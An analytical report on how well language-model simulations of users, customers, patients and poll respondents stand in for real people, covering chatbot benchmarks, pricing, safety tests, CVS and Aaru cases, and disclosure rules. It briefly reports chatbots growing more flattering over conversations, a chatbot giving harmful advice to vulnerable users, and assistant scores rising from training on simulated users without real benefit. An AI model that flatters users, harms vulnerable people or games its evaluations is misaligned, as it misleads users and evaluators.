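If simulated customers make every assistant look better by the same amount, the better assistant still ranks higher. *GAUGE* (2026) ranked 25 assistants using a language-model judge that read their conversations with simulated users, and found a correlation of 0.94 with their ranking by a programmed check of success. The programmed check also used simulated conversations, so the correlation doesn't show that real customers would produce the same ranking. *GAUGE* also found that satisfaction was unrelated to success, even when people gave the ratings.

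*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares simulated users with real ones. In the study, 530 people from 52 countries talked to four chatbots without knowing which was which, then ranked them. GPT-4o repeated the experiment in the role of each participant, using a profile the person had supplied two years earlier. The simulated users put the chatbots in the same overall order as people did, and the strengths of their preferences correlated with people's at 0.98. This result is encouraging but not conclusive, because the study covered only four chatbots. When GPT-4o instead read the people's own conversations and ranked the chatbots, it swapped the top two, which people had rated almost equally.

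Some of the agreement between people and simulated users may come from their shared bias toward longer and more flattering replies. The two winning chatbots wrote longer replies than the others, so simulated users might be less useful for comparing chatbots whose replies are equally long.

Simulated users matched individual people's rankings poorly. They picked the same favourite as the person in 32.3% of trials, compared with 25% by chance. People's own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 68.8% of the time. GPT-4o also strongly favoured whichever chatbot came first in its prompt, ranking it best in 44.9% of trials, compared with 7.2% for the last one. Kirk and colleagues shuffled the order, so this bias largely cancelled out in the totals. A company that always listed its new version first would probably conclude that the new version was better.

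*On Evaluating User Simulators* compared six simulators using 351 real sessions in which people made things such as apps and games with an AI agent. The simulator that behaved most like the users was not the best at ranking the agents. The same language model labelled the real and simulated reactions used to rank the agents, so any bias it had could have made the two sets of rankings agree more closely.

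Small differences between assistants' scores may reflect measurement error. If two assistants each pass about 70% of 165 tasks on one attempt, the margin of error on the difference can be as large as ten points. The range of results in the study by Seshadri and colleagues shows that testing the assistants with different simulators could add an error of similar size. Both assistants should attempt the same tasks with the same simulators, several times each.

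### Predicting success with people

The evidence doesn't support treating a simulated success rate as a forecast of success with real users. In Zhou and colleagues' study, which used the same assistant and tasks throughout, some simulators overstated success by up to 14 points and others understated it. The error depends on the simulator, the difficulty of the task and the customer, so a company can't correct its own score by subtracting a fixed amount. If the company also trained its assistant on simulated users, the score may have risen without any benefit to real users, as in the Berkeley experiment by Suh and colleagues.

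A simulator may be able to predict changes in the failure rate if its builder trains it on the company's own conversations, as Zhu and colleagues did for their mental health chatbot. That would help the company spot a worse version of its chatbot, but the predicted rates could still all be too low.

Zhou and colleagues recommend simulating broadly and having people do a smaller set of tasks that covers every subject and level of difficulty. Even 200 conversations with people would be enough to estimate the overall success rate to within about seven percentage points, though estimating it for separate groups of customers would take more.

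### Safety tests

Safety tests often concern rare users, such as people in a mental health crisis. A simulator that matches the average user can still leave them out. In the experiment by Williams and colleagues, for example, a test without the few vulnerable users would have missed the chatbot's harmful advice.

*PRISM-X* included conversations about emotional wellbeing, though it wasn't a safety evaluation. People's conversations varied more on this subject than on any other, while the simulated ones were much alike. Simulated users also avoided starting conversations about some sensitive political subjects that people raised, such as abortion. A developer who generated thousands of conversations this way could still test only a narrow range of situations.

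Flattery also developed differently with simulated users. In conversations with people, a flattering reply tended to make the next user message more flattering, which made the chatbot more flattering in turn. With simulated users, the chatbot instead became less flattering when the user became more flattering. A simulated test could therefore miss a harmful spiral that develops over a long conversation with a person. Language models scored the flattery, and the effects were small from one message to the next.

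Medical researchers have compared simulated patients with people playing patients. *Automatic Interactive Evaluation for Large Language Models with State Aware Patient Simulator* (2024) reports that its simulator behaved more like these people than other simulators did, and more consistently than the people themselves. Consistency makes a test easier to repeat, but real patients forget symptoms, misunderstand questions and change their accounts. People playing patients may not do these things in the same way as people who are ill.

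### What sellers of service agents publish

Sierra has published τ-bench's tasks and code, which allowed outsiders to replace the simulated customers with people. *Benchmarking agents in collaborative real world scenarios* describes an audit of Sierra's simulators that found errors such as ending a conversation too early. For telephone support, Sierra now restricts what the simulated customer can do and see, so that it doesn't invent settings the phone lacks. These measures make the test fairer to the assistant and check whether the simulated customer follows its instructions, but they don't check whether it behaves like a real caller.

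Parloa and Salesforce sell the agents that they test with simulated users, so they benefit from high scores. They also have records of real customers using those agents, which Zhou and Seshadri lacked. For each past version of an agent, they could report the simulated success rate before release and the share of real requests that the agent resolved afterwards. They should count a request as resolved only if the customer didn't have to come back with the same problem, because some customers who give up look the same in the logs as satisfied ones.

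## Deciding what a product decision can rest on

A simulation that can't forecast sales may still be good enough to weed out the worst of forty slogans, so its accuracy alone doesn't settle whether to use it. Before looking at any simulated answers, a company should write down:

1. the decision, and what the company would do with no research at all
2. the quantity the decision turns on, such as the share of customers who would cancel after a price rise
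3. how large an error in that quantity would change the decision
4. the cost of being wrong, who would bear it and how soon anyone would notice

A company can reasonably rely on simulation alone if a mistake would do little damage, show up quickly and be easy to reverse, or if the company would otherwise guess. Simulated respondents can also narrow down a long list of options before real people make the final choice. The company should rely on real people alone if a mistake could hurt someone, if a plausible error in the simulation would change the decision, or if asking people is so quick that simulation saves no time.

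Suppose a company will build a feature if at least 30% of customers want it. If 80% of simulated customers want it, the simulation would have to be off by more than 50 points for the decision to be wrong. If only 35% do, an error of six points is enough. Verasight's tests on everyday subjects found average errors of 14.5 and 19.8 points.

### Forty slogans

A company choosing among forty slogans could have simulated customers rate them all, then show only the top ten to people. Having people rate all forty might take thousands of ratings, and a weak slogan does little harm because the company can replace it.

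The risk of discarding the slogan people like best depends on the correlation between simulated and human ratings across slogans. The table is based on the assumption that both sets of ratings roughly follow bell curves.

| Correlation | Chance that people's favourite is among the ten kept |
|---|---|
| 0 (no relationship) | 25% |
| 0.2 | about 40% |
| 0.5 | about 67% |
| 0.7 | about 86% |

The Colgate-Palmolive test reached 0.72 for product ideas, but slogans may be harder or easier to simulate. To find out, the company can have people rate the ten selected slogans along with five chosen at random from the thirty rejected ones. If the rejected slogans do as well as the selected ones, the simulation isn't helping. If the slogans are for online advertisements, the company could skip the simulation, show all forty to real people and count the clicks.

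### A price rise

Suppose a company makes $6 profit on a $10 monthly subscription and is considering raising the price to $12, which would increase the profit to $8 per customer. The increase raises total profit only if more than 75% of customers stay (6 ÷ 8). If a simulation predicts that 15% will leave, but the true figure is more than ten percentage points higher, the increase would reduce total profit.

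Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, in *Using LLMs for Market Research*, found that training a model on earlier human surveys brought its simulated preferences closer to people's. The improvement extended to new features of the same kind of product, but not to new kinds of product or to differences between customer segments. They recommend using language models to supplement human studies, not replace them. MSI's *How Well Do LLMs Predict WTP?*, a summary of research on willingness to pay, likewise concludes that a model without such training can estimate it for existing features but needs human data for new ones.

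A company with past surveys of its own customers could therefore use simulation to narrow ten possible prices to two or three. It should then choose among those by offering each to a random group of real customers, because what people say in surveys they would pay differs from what they actually pay.

Experiments with real customers carry risks too. Stackpole's *Generative AI as a tool for market research* describes a price test for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, that spread on social media and angered developers until the company backtracked. The article suggests that Anthropic could have simulated the response first. A simulated developer might well have complained, which would have been a useful warning, but the article gives no evidence that a simulation would have predicted the size of the backlash.

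### A chatbot for vulnerable users

For a chatbot that will talk to people in distress, the decision turns on how often it gives a seriously harmful reply. The tolerable rate may be very low, and a simple rule gives the number of conversations needed to check it. If a company sees no harmful replies in a random sample of conversations, it can be 95% confident that:

rate of harmful conversations < about 3 ÷ number of conversations

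To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, the company needs 30,000 conversations without a harmful reply. Simulated users could supply those quickly, but the rule applies only to the kind of conversation in the sample. In the international comparison by Kirk and colleagues, simulated users' conversations about emotional wellbeing were much alike, so 30,000 of them might cover only a few of the situations real users bring.

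A simulated failure should therefore be enough to stop a release, but a company should never approve a release on simulated successes alone. Testing an unfinished chatbot on people in crisis would also be wrong. A safer order is to use simulated users to find faults, fix them, and then have clinicians and people who have recovered from a crisis play users. The company can then admit a small number of informed, consenting users while trained staff read the conversations and can step in. Before each stage, it should write down what would make it stop.

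### Why past accuracy doesn't settle a new question

Matching people's answers to a hundred old questions doesn't establish that a simulation can stand in for people on the next one, though a vendor will naturally argue that it does. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) explains why, and uses results from econometrics to set out two conditions that a simulation must meet before its answers can replace people's.

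The model must not have been trained on the test questions, or on others of the kind it will be asked. Few researchers check for this. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing language models with people, and only one of those studies used new scenarios.

The simulation's errors must also be unrelated to whatever the client wants to learn. Errors that cancel out in the total, for example, can still distort the difference between younger and older customers. High accuracy doesn't prevent such distortion. In one demonstration that Hullman and colleagues cite, a language model labelled 90% of the data correctly, but an analysis based on its labels was off by roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

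A client can be sure that a simulation's errors on a new question are harmless only by collecting people's answers to that question, and would then hardly need the simulation. This is a strong argument against treating a simulated figure as a measurement. But it shows only that the figure comes without a guarantee, and companies make many decisions without one.

A client can also validly generalize from a sample if it defines the whole set of questions beforehand. Suppose an online shop has 500 product descriptions to test. It picks 50 at random, has people rate them and measures the simulation's error. Because the 50 are a random sample, the average error on them is a fair estimate of the average error on the other 450, even if the model has seen some of the descriptions before. The result doesn't show which of the 450 ratings are wrong, and it doesn't apply to next year's products.

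The best reply to Hullman and colleagues is that exploration doesn't need such guarantees. John Horton, an economist at MIT, told Stackpole that simulation is a dress rehearsal for expensive research and shouldn't have the last word. A company might build and test three or four versions of something, he says, but never 700,000. He adds that most organizations do no informal early research of this kind, so the realistic alternative is often a guess. In Filippas, Horton and Manning (2024), *Large language models as economic agents*, he and two colleagues compare simulated people to *homo economicus*, the simplified rational person in economic theory. Economists learn from that imaginary person without believing that anyone is like him. (Horton co-founded Expected Parrot, which makes software for research with simulated and real people, and he advises Anthropic.)

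Hullman and colleagues agree that exploration is less risky, but they doubt that it always saves work. They cite a study that used language models to simulate 156 published experiments. The models reproduced up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced statistically significant effects in up to 83% of the cases where people had shown none.

Suppose a company has 100 ideas for improving its website, ten of which would work. At those rates, the simulation would pick out eight of the ten good ideas and 75 of the 90 useless ones, leaving 83 to test with people, with no higher a proportion of good ideas than the original 100. These are the worst and best rates across several models, so a single model could do better or worse, and ranking the ideas by the size of the simulated effect may work better than counting every significant one. Simulations can also get the direction of small effects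 wrong. In another cited study, they got the direction right for 10 of 12 effects, and the two they got wrong were among the smaller ones.

Horton's argument is therefore convincing when real people test the ideas that pass the simulation and losing a good idea does little harm. A company can find out how well this works for its own products by recording every simulated ranking before the human test and comparing it with the human results. Within a year or so, it would have better evidence about its own decisions than any vendor's brochure.

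### Correcting a simulation with real answers

When a decision needs an accurate figure, a company can ask some real people and use their answers to correct the simulation. It asks a sample of customers the question, simulates those same customers and also simulates a much larger panel. The simplest correction is:

corrected average = average of the large simulated panel + average of (human answer − simulated answer) for the people asked

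Suppose 62% of a large simulated panel would subscribe to a delivery service. Of 200 real customers, 45% say they would, compared with 60% of the simulations of those same customers. The simulation is 15 points too high for the customers the company can check, so subtracting 15 points from the panel's 62% gives a corrected estimate of 47%.

The correction removes the simulation's average bias, apart from random error, however large the bias is. But it can make the estimate less precise than the human answers alone. If the simulations are poor at telling individuals apart, subtracting them from people's answers adds noise. A weighted version avoids this:

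corrected average = human average + weight × (average of the large simulated panel − simulated average for the people asked)

A weight of 1 gives the simple correction, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulation. For a very large simulated panel, the best weight is:

best weight = correlation × (standard deviation of human answers ÷ standard deviation of simulated answers)

The correlation here is the one across people. With the best weight:

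variance of the estimate = variance with people alone × (1 − correlation²)

The table shows how many people a company using a simulation would have to ask to match the precision of asking 1,000 people without one. The figures apply if simulated answers vary as much as human ones.

| Correlation across people | People needed with the simple correction | People needed with the best weight |
|---|---|---|
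| 0.2 | 1,600 | 960 |
| 0.4 | 1,200 | 840 |
| 0.6 | 800 | 640 |
| 0.8 | 400 | 360 |

The Columbia twins had an average correlation of about 0.2, which would save a company 40 interviews out of 1,000. If each answer costs $5, the simulation would save $200. With the simple correction, the company would need 600 more people than with no simulation.

Published savings are also modest. Hullman and colleagues describe a study of moral dilemmas that combined 10,000 human decisions with 100,000 simulated ones. The combined result was at most as precise as one from 11,275 human decisions alone, which is roughly what you'd expect if simulated and human decisions had a correlation of 0.35. In a separate test on two large surveys, with 100 human answers, the gain was at most 14%. Better models would help, but people's own inconsistency limits how much.

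The method works only if the real and simulated people come from the same population, or if the company weights them to match. If the 200 customers are unusually loyal, the corrected figure will describe loyal customers. The model also must not have been trained on the human answers used for the correction. A company that wants separate figures for younger and older customers has to survey enough people in each group, because correcting the overall figure doesn't correct the figures for each group. Each new question also needs its own human answers, for the reasons Hullman and colleagues give.

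A company that has asked enough people to estimate a simulation's bias reliably may already have enough answers to make the decision without the simulation. Correcting for the bias makes most sense when human answers are expensive, the simulation is good at telling individuals apart, and the decision requires great precision.

### What clients have reported

The fullest account by a client is CVS Health's *The Flight Simulator for Management*. The pharmacy company knew from earlier research that patients' experiences were linked to whether they took their medicine, and it wanted to know which parts of the experience mattered. It asked simulated patients to make trade-offs between those parts. Trust in the pharmacy and confidence that it handled medicines correctly mattered most, followed by convenience. When the researchers questioned simulated patients who weren't taking their medicine,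 the patients mentioned confusing instructions, worry about refill timing and bad service.

In Fierce Healthcare's *A look at how CVS is leaning on 'agentic twins'*, an executive said that making refills simpler was a clear, practical lesson from the work. Pharmacists might have suggested this sensible change without a simulation. Asking them first to list the likely barriers would have shown how much the simulation added.

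The company hasn't reported whether patients took more medicine as a result. Its paper says that simulations helped identify which reminders, education and benefits increase the intent to refill a prescription, but this was the intent of simulated patients. A pharmacy chain is unusually well placed to measure what real patients do, since it could introduce easier refills in a random half of its shops and count the prescriptions collected.

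The Next Web's account of the 400,000 twins made the simulation sound more decisive than it was. CVS Health says that simulations help it choose what to test and don't replace research with people. In its paper, the company still relies on live studies to decide high-stakes questions. This is the right way to divide the work, though outsiders can't tell how often a live study overturned a simulated result.

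The paper's second example is the preparation of a national pharmacy service for pets. Researchers drew four insights from simulated pet owners, turned the insights into six concepts and tested the concepts on the simulated owners too. That took three days instead of two to three months. CVS says the shortlisted concepts were more likely to lead to prescriptions but gives no prescription figures. Because the same simulated owners supplied the insights and judged the concepts, the test could have missed a mistake about real pet owners.

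IT Brew's *How CVS Health is dabbling in digital twin technology* (2026) reports that CVS puts the accuracy of its simulations at 85% to 95% compared with traditional studies. The paper says "up to 95%" and that simulations predicted the direction and relative size of some new results before the human research took place. Those predictions would be better evidence than the percentages if CVS published them with the results.

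Spindrift, an American maker of sparkling water, is Aaru's best-known example of a new product. Roytburg reports that Aaru's work with the company "led to" its first still tea. But Creative Brands' *Spindrift steps beyond sparkle with launch of first still tea range* says that Spindrift spent three years developing the tea, and Beverage Industry's *Spindrift enters tea category* (2026) reported the launch in March 2026. If so, development began around March 2023, a year before Aaru's founders started their company. Aaru probably wasn't the source of the idea, though it may have influenced the flavours, the marketing or the decision to go ahead.

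The launch also doesn't show that the advice was good. *Spindrift breaks new ground with iced tea launch*, from Creative Brands, reports that the tea went on sale through Amazon, Spindrift's own channels and selected shops, in a category whose sales had fallen 1.9% the year before. None of these accounts gives sales figures for the tea. Even if it sold well, judging the advice would require comparing its sales with what Aaru predicted and what Spindrift's managers had expected.

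Wealthfront's head of user research says on Simile's website that the product expanded the scope of the team's qualitative research "by 15x without losing depth". This measures how much research the team did, not whether Wealthfront's finance app improved. The team uses the simulated customers to find subjects for further research, which is a low-risk use. It would be useful to know how many of those subjects turned out to matter to real customers.

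None of these clients describes a decision that went wrong because of a simulation. That is weak evidence of success, because neither a vendor nor its client gains by publicizing a failure. And if a company drops a good product because simulated customers rejected it, there are no sales data to reveal the mistake.

### What goes missing when nobody is observed

A researcher who visits the customer with the broken kettle might find her holding the lid on with a clothes peg. The customer may not think this worth mentioning, but it could give the manufacturer an idea for a better hinge. A simulated customer can produce such a detail only if the prompt and the model's training make it likely, and the company still has to find out whether any real customers do it.

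Political campaigns face the same problem with simulated focus groups. *Here Come the Synthetic Voters* (Karpas, 2026) describes the hope that campaigns could put voters of every background under a microscope. Claudio Novelli of Yale's Digital Ethics Lab, one of the researchers interviewed, set out to test whether the comparison holds. The comparison is a good test because a microscope can show its user something nobody has described.

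Simulation can also change which questions a company asks. Hullman and colleagues expect language models to be better at simulating reactions to written messages than at anticipating the effects of tone of voice or gesture. A team that relies on these models may test dozens of slogans and never discover that the packaging is hard to open. The paper borrows the term *illusion of exploratory breadth* for researchers' belief that they are exploring every possibility when they are exploring only those that suit the tool.

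Simulated customers are most attractive for groups that are hard to recruit. CVS told IT Brew that its twins let it simulate studies of people with weakened immune systems. Twins built from long interviews with such patients may be much better than an invented persona. But a model has the least to draw on for groups that have written little online, and a company that can't reach them can't check the answers either. Hullman and colleagues cite a study in which models simulated people describing what it is like to have a particular identity. The descriptions were closer to outsiders' ideas of the group than to what its members said. Smith's finding at Pew that simulated samples exaggerate differences between groups is consistent with this.

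CVS investigates further when a twin gives an unusual answer, according to Fierce Healthcare. This will catch some errors but miss wrong answers that sound reasonable, so a company should also check a random sample of the ordinary answers.

Simulations can also go out of date without any visible sign. If simulated customers give the same answers every quarter, real customers may not have changed, or the model may be missing the change. Suppose a competitor's data breach makes customers nervous about saving their card details. The next survey of real customers would pick this up even if nobody had thought to look for it, while a twin built from last year's interviews would keep answering as if the breach had never happened.

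CVS Health recommends monitoring this drift and recalibrating, which requires new answers from people. One way is to ask about 400 customers the same few questions every quarter and compare their answers with the simulated ones. This would usually reveal a new error of seven percentage points or more. The company should also repeat the check whenever the vendor changes the underlying model, because the change can shift the simulated answers even if customers' opinions stay the same.

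Simulated data could eventually make human data less useful too. 50+1 (2026), a site that averages opinion polls, warns of a loop in which simulations learn from polls that include simulated answers. A company that adds simulated answers to its customer database should label them permanently, so that nobody later uses them to build or test a new simulation.

### When simulated answers pass for people's

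In March 2026, the American nonprofit Heartland Forward released what it called polling results on maternal health. The figures came from a simulation by Aaru, not from answers given by real people. The release, *New National Research Finds Americans Ready to Act on Maternal Health*, says that nearly 60% of Americans "report direct or secondhand experience" with complications of pregnancy or childbirth. Its closing note describes the simulation as a "simulation-based polling methodology surveying general-population adults", which a reader could easily take to mean that Aaru had questioned adults.

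The claim about complications is particularly misleading because it concerns what has happened to people, and a simulated person has never been pregnant or had a sister nearly die in childbirth. The model can estimate how common such experiences are, but establishing the actual rate would require medical records or a survey of real people.

Heartland Forward's *Topline Results Maternal Health Poll* (2026) also says that Aaru's approach, unlike traditional polling, isn't subject to factors such as bias, respondent fatigue and interviewer effects. The simulation involved no respondent fatigue or human interviewer, but outside tests have repeatedly found that simulations can be badly biased.

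Axios reported the findings on March 19. According to Weatherby and Recht's *This Is What Will Ruin Public Opinion Polling for Good*, the story didn't originally mention that they came from a simulation, and Axios later added an editor's note and a clarification. Axios' *Olivia Walton* (2026) now calls Aaru "an AI simulation research firm". On March 31, Axios' *Heartland Forward targets maternal mortality — but Arkansas lags* (2026) reported that 88% of Americans recognize maternal mortality as a serious issue, in a sentence that attributes the figure to the nonprofit and doesn't mention simulation. A note at the end of a report is easily lost when somebody quotes a number from the middle, so the word "simulated" belongs in the same sentence or chart title as the number.

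50+1 responded by excluding any poll with AI-generated respondents from its averages, even if the poll also includes real people. The post's writer has also tested simulated polls for Verasight, which sells human surveys. One reason given for the exclusion is that averaging polls reduces error because different pollsters make different mistakes, but simulations from different companies rely on much the same text and data, so they probably share many of their mistakes. Banning mixtures is stricter than is statistically necessary, since a properly corrected estimate still depends on people's answers, but it is sensible for a site that can't inspect every pollster's correction.

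Professional codes already cover much of this. AAPOR's code of ethics requires members to disclose how they selected respondents, how many took part and what the questions were. Britain's Market Research Society requires that the data adequately support any findings its members publish. The 2025 revision of the international code from ESOMAR, a global research association, and the International Chamber of Commerce extended researchers' duty of transparency to artificial intelligence and synthetic data. Many research agencies are also certified under the international standard ISO 20252. The standard's 2019 edition predates today's simulated respondents, so a buyer should ask which edition a certificate refers to and whether it covers the simulation.

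The codes generally bind only members and companies that sign up to them, while consumer law applies to any company that advertises. In the United States, a company needs a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. The Federal Trade Commission applied this rule in 2025 to Workado, which had advertised its detector of AI-written text as 98% accurate. The commission said that independent testing had found the detector 53% accurate on general text, and that the model had been trained to classify academic writing. The commission's order bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

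The case didn't involve simulated respondents, but the same reasoning could apply to a vendor that measures accuracy on political questions and then advertises the result to coffee companies. It could also affect the vendor's clients. If an advertisement says that nine in ten parents prefer a brand of nappies, readers will assume that someone asked parents. Quoting a simulated parent as a real customer would be riskier still, because an American rule that took effect in October 2024 prohibits testimonials from people who don't exist.

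Anyone who publishes simulated results should state that no people answered the questions, name the model and the date, describe the human data behind the simulation, and give the simulation's measured error on similar questions. They should leave out any margin of error based on the number of simulated respondents. CVS Health proposes giving each simulated result a confidence score from 0% to 100%. These scores would help if the company checked them against people's answers and found, for example, that about 80% of the findings scored at 80% were right.

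A buyer can write most of these protections into the contract. It can require a minimum accuracy on new questions, measured against its own customers' answers, as well as notice of any change to the model and the right to publish its test results. It should also settle who pays if the vendor's accuracy claim proves false, because a standard software contract may limit the vendor's liability to the fees, which could be far less than the cost of a failed launch.
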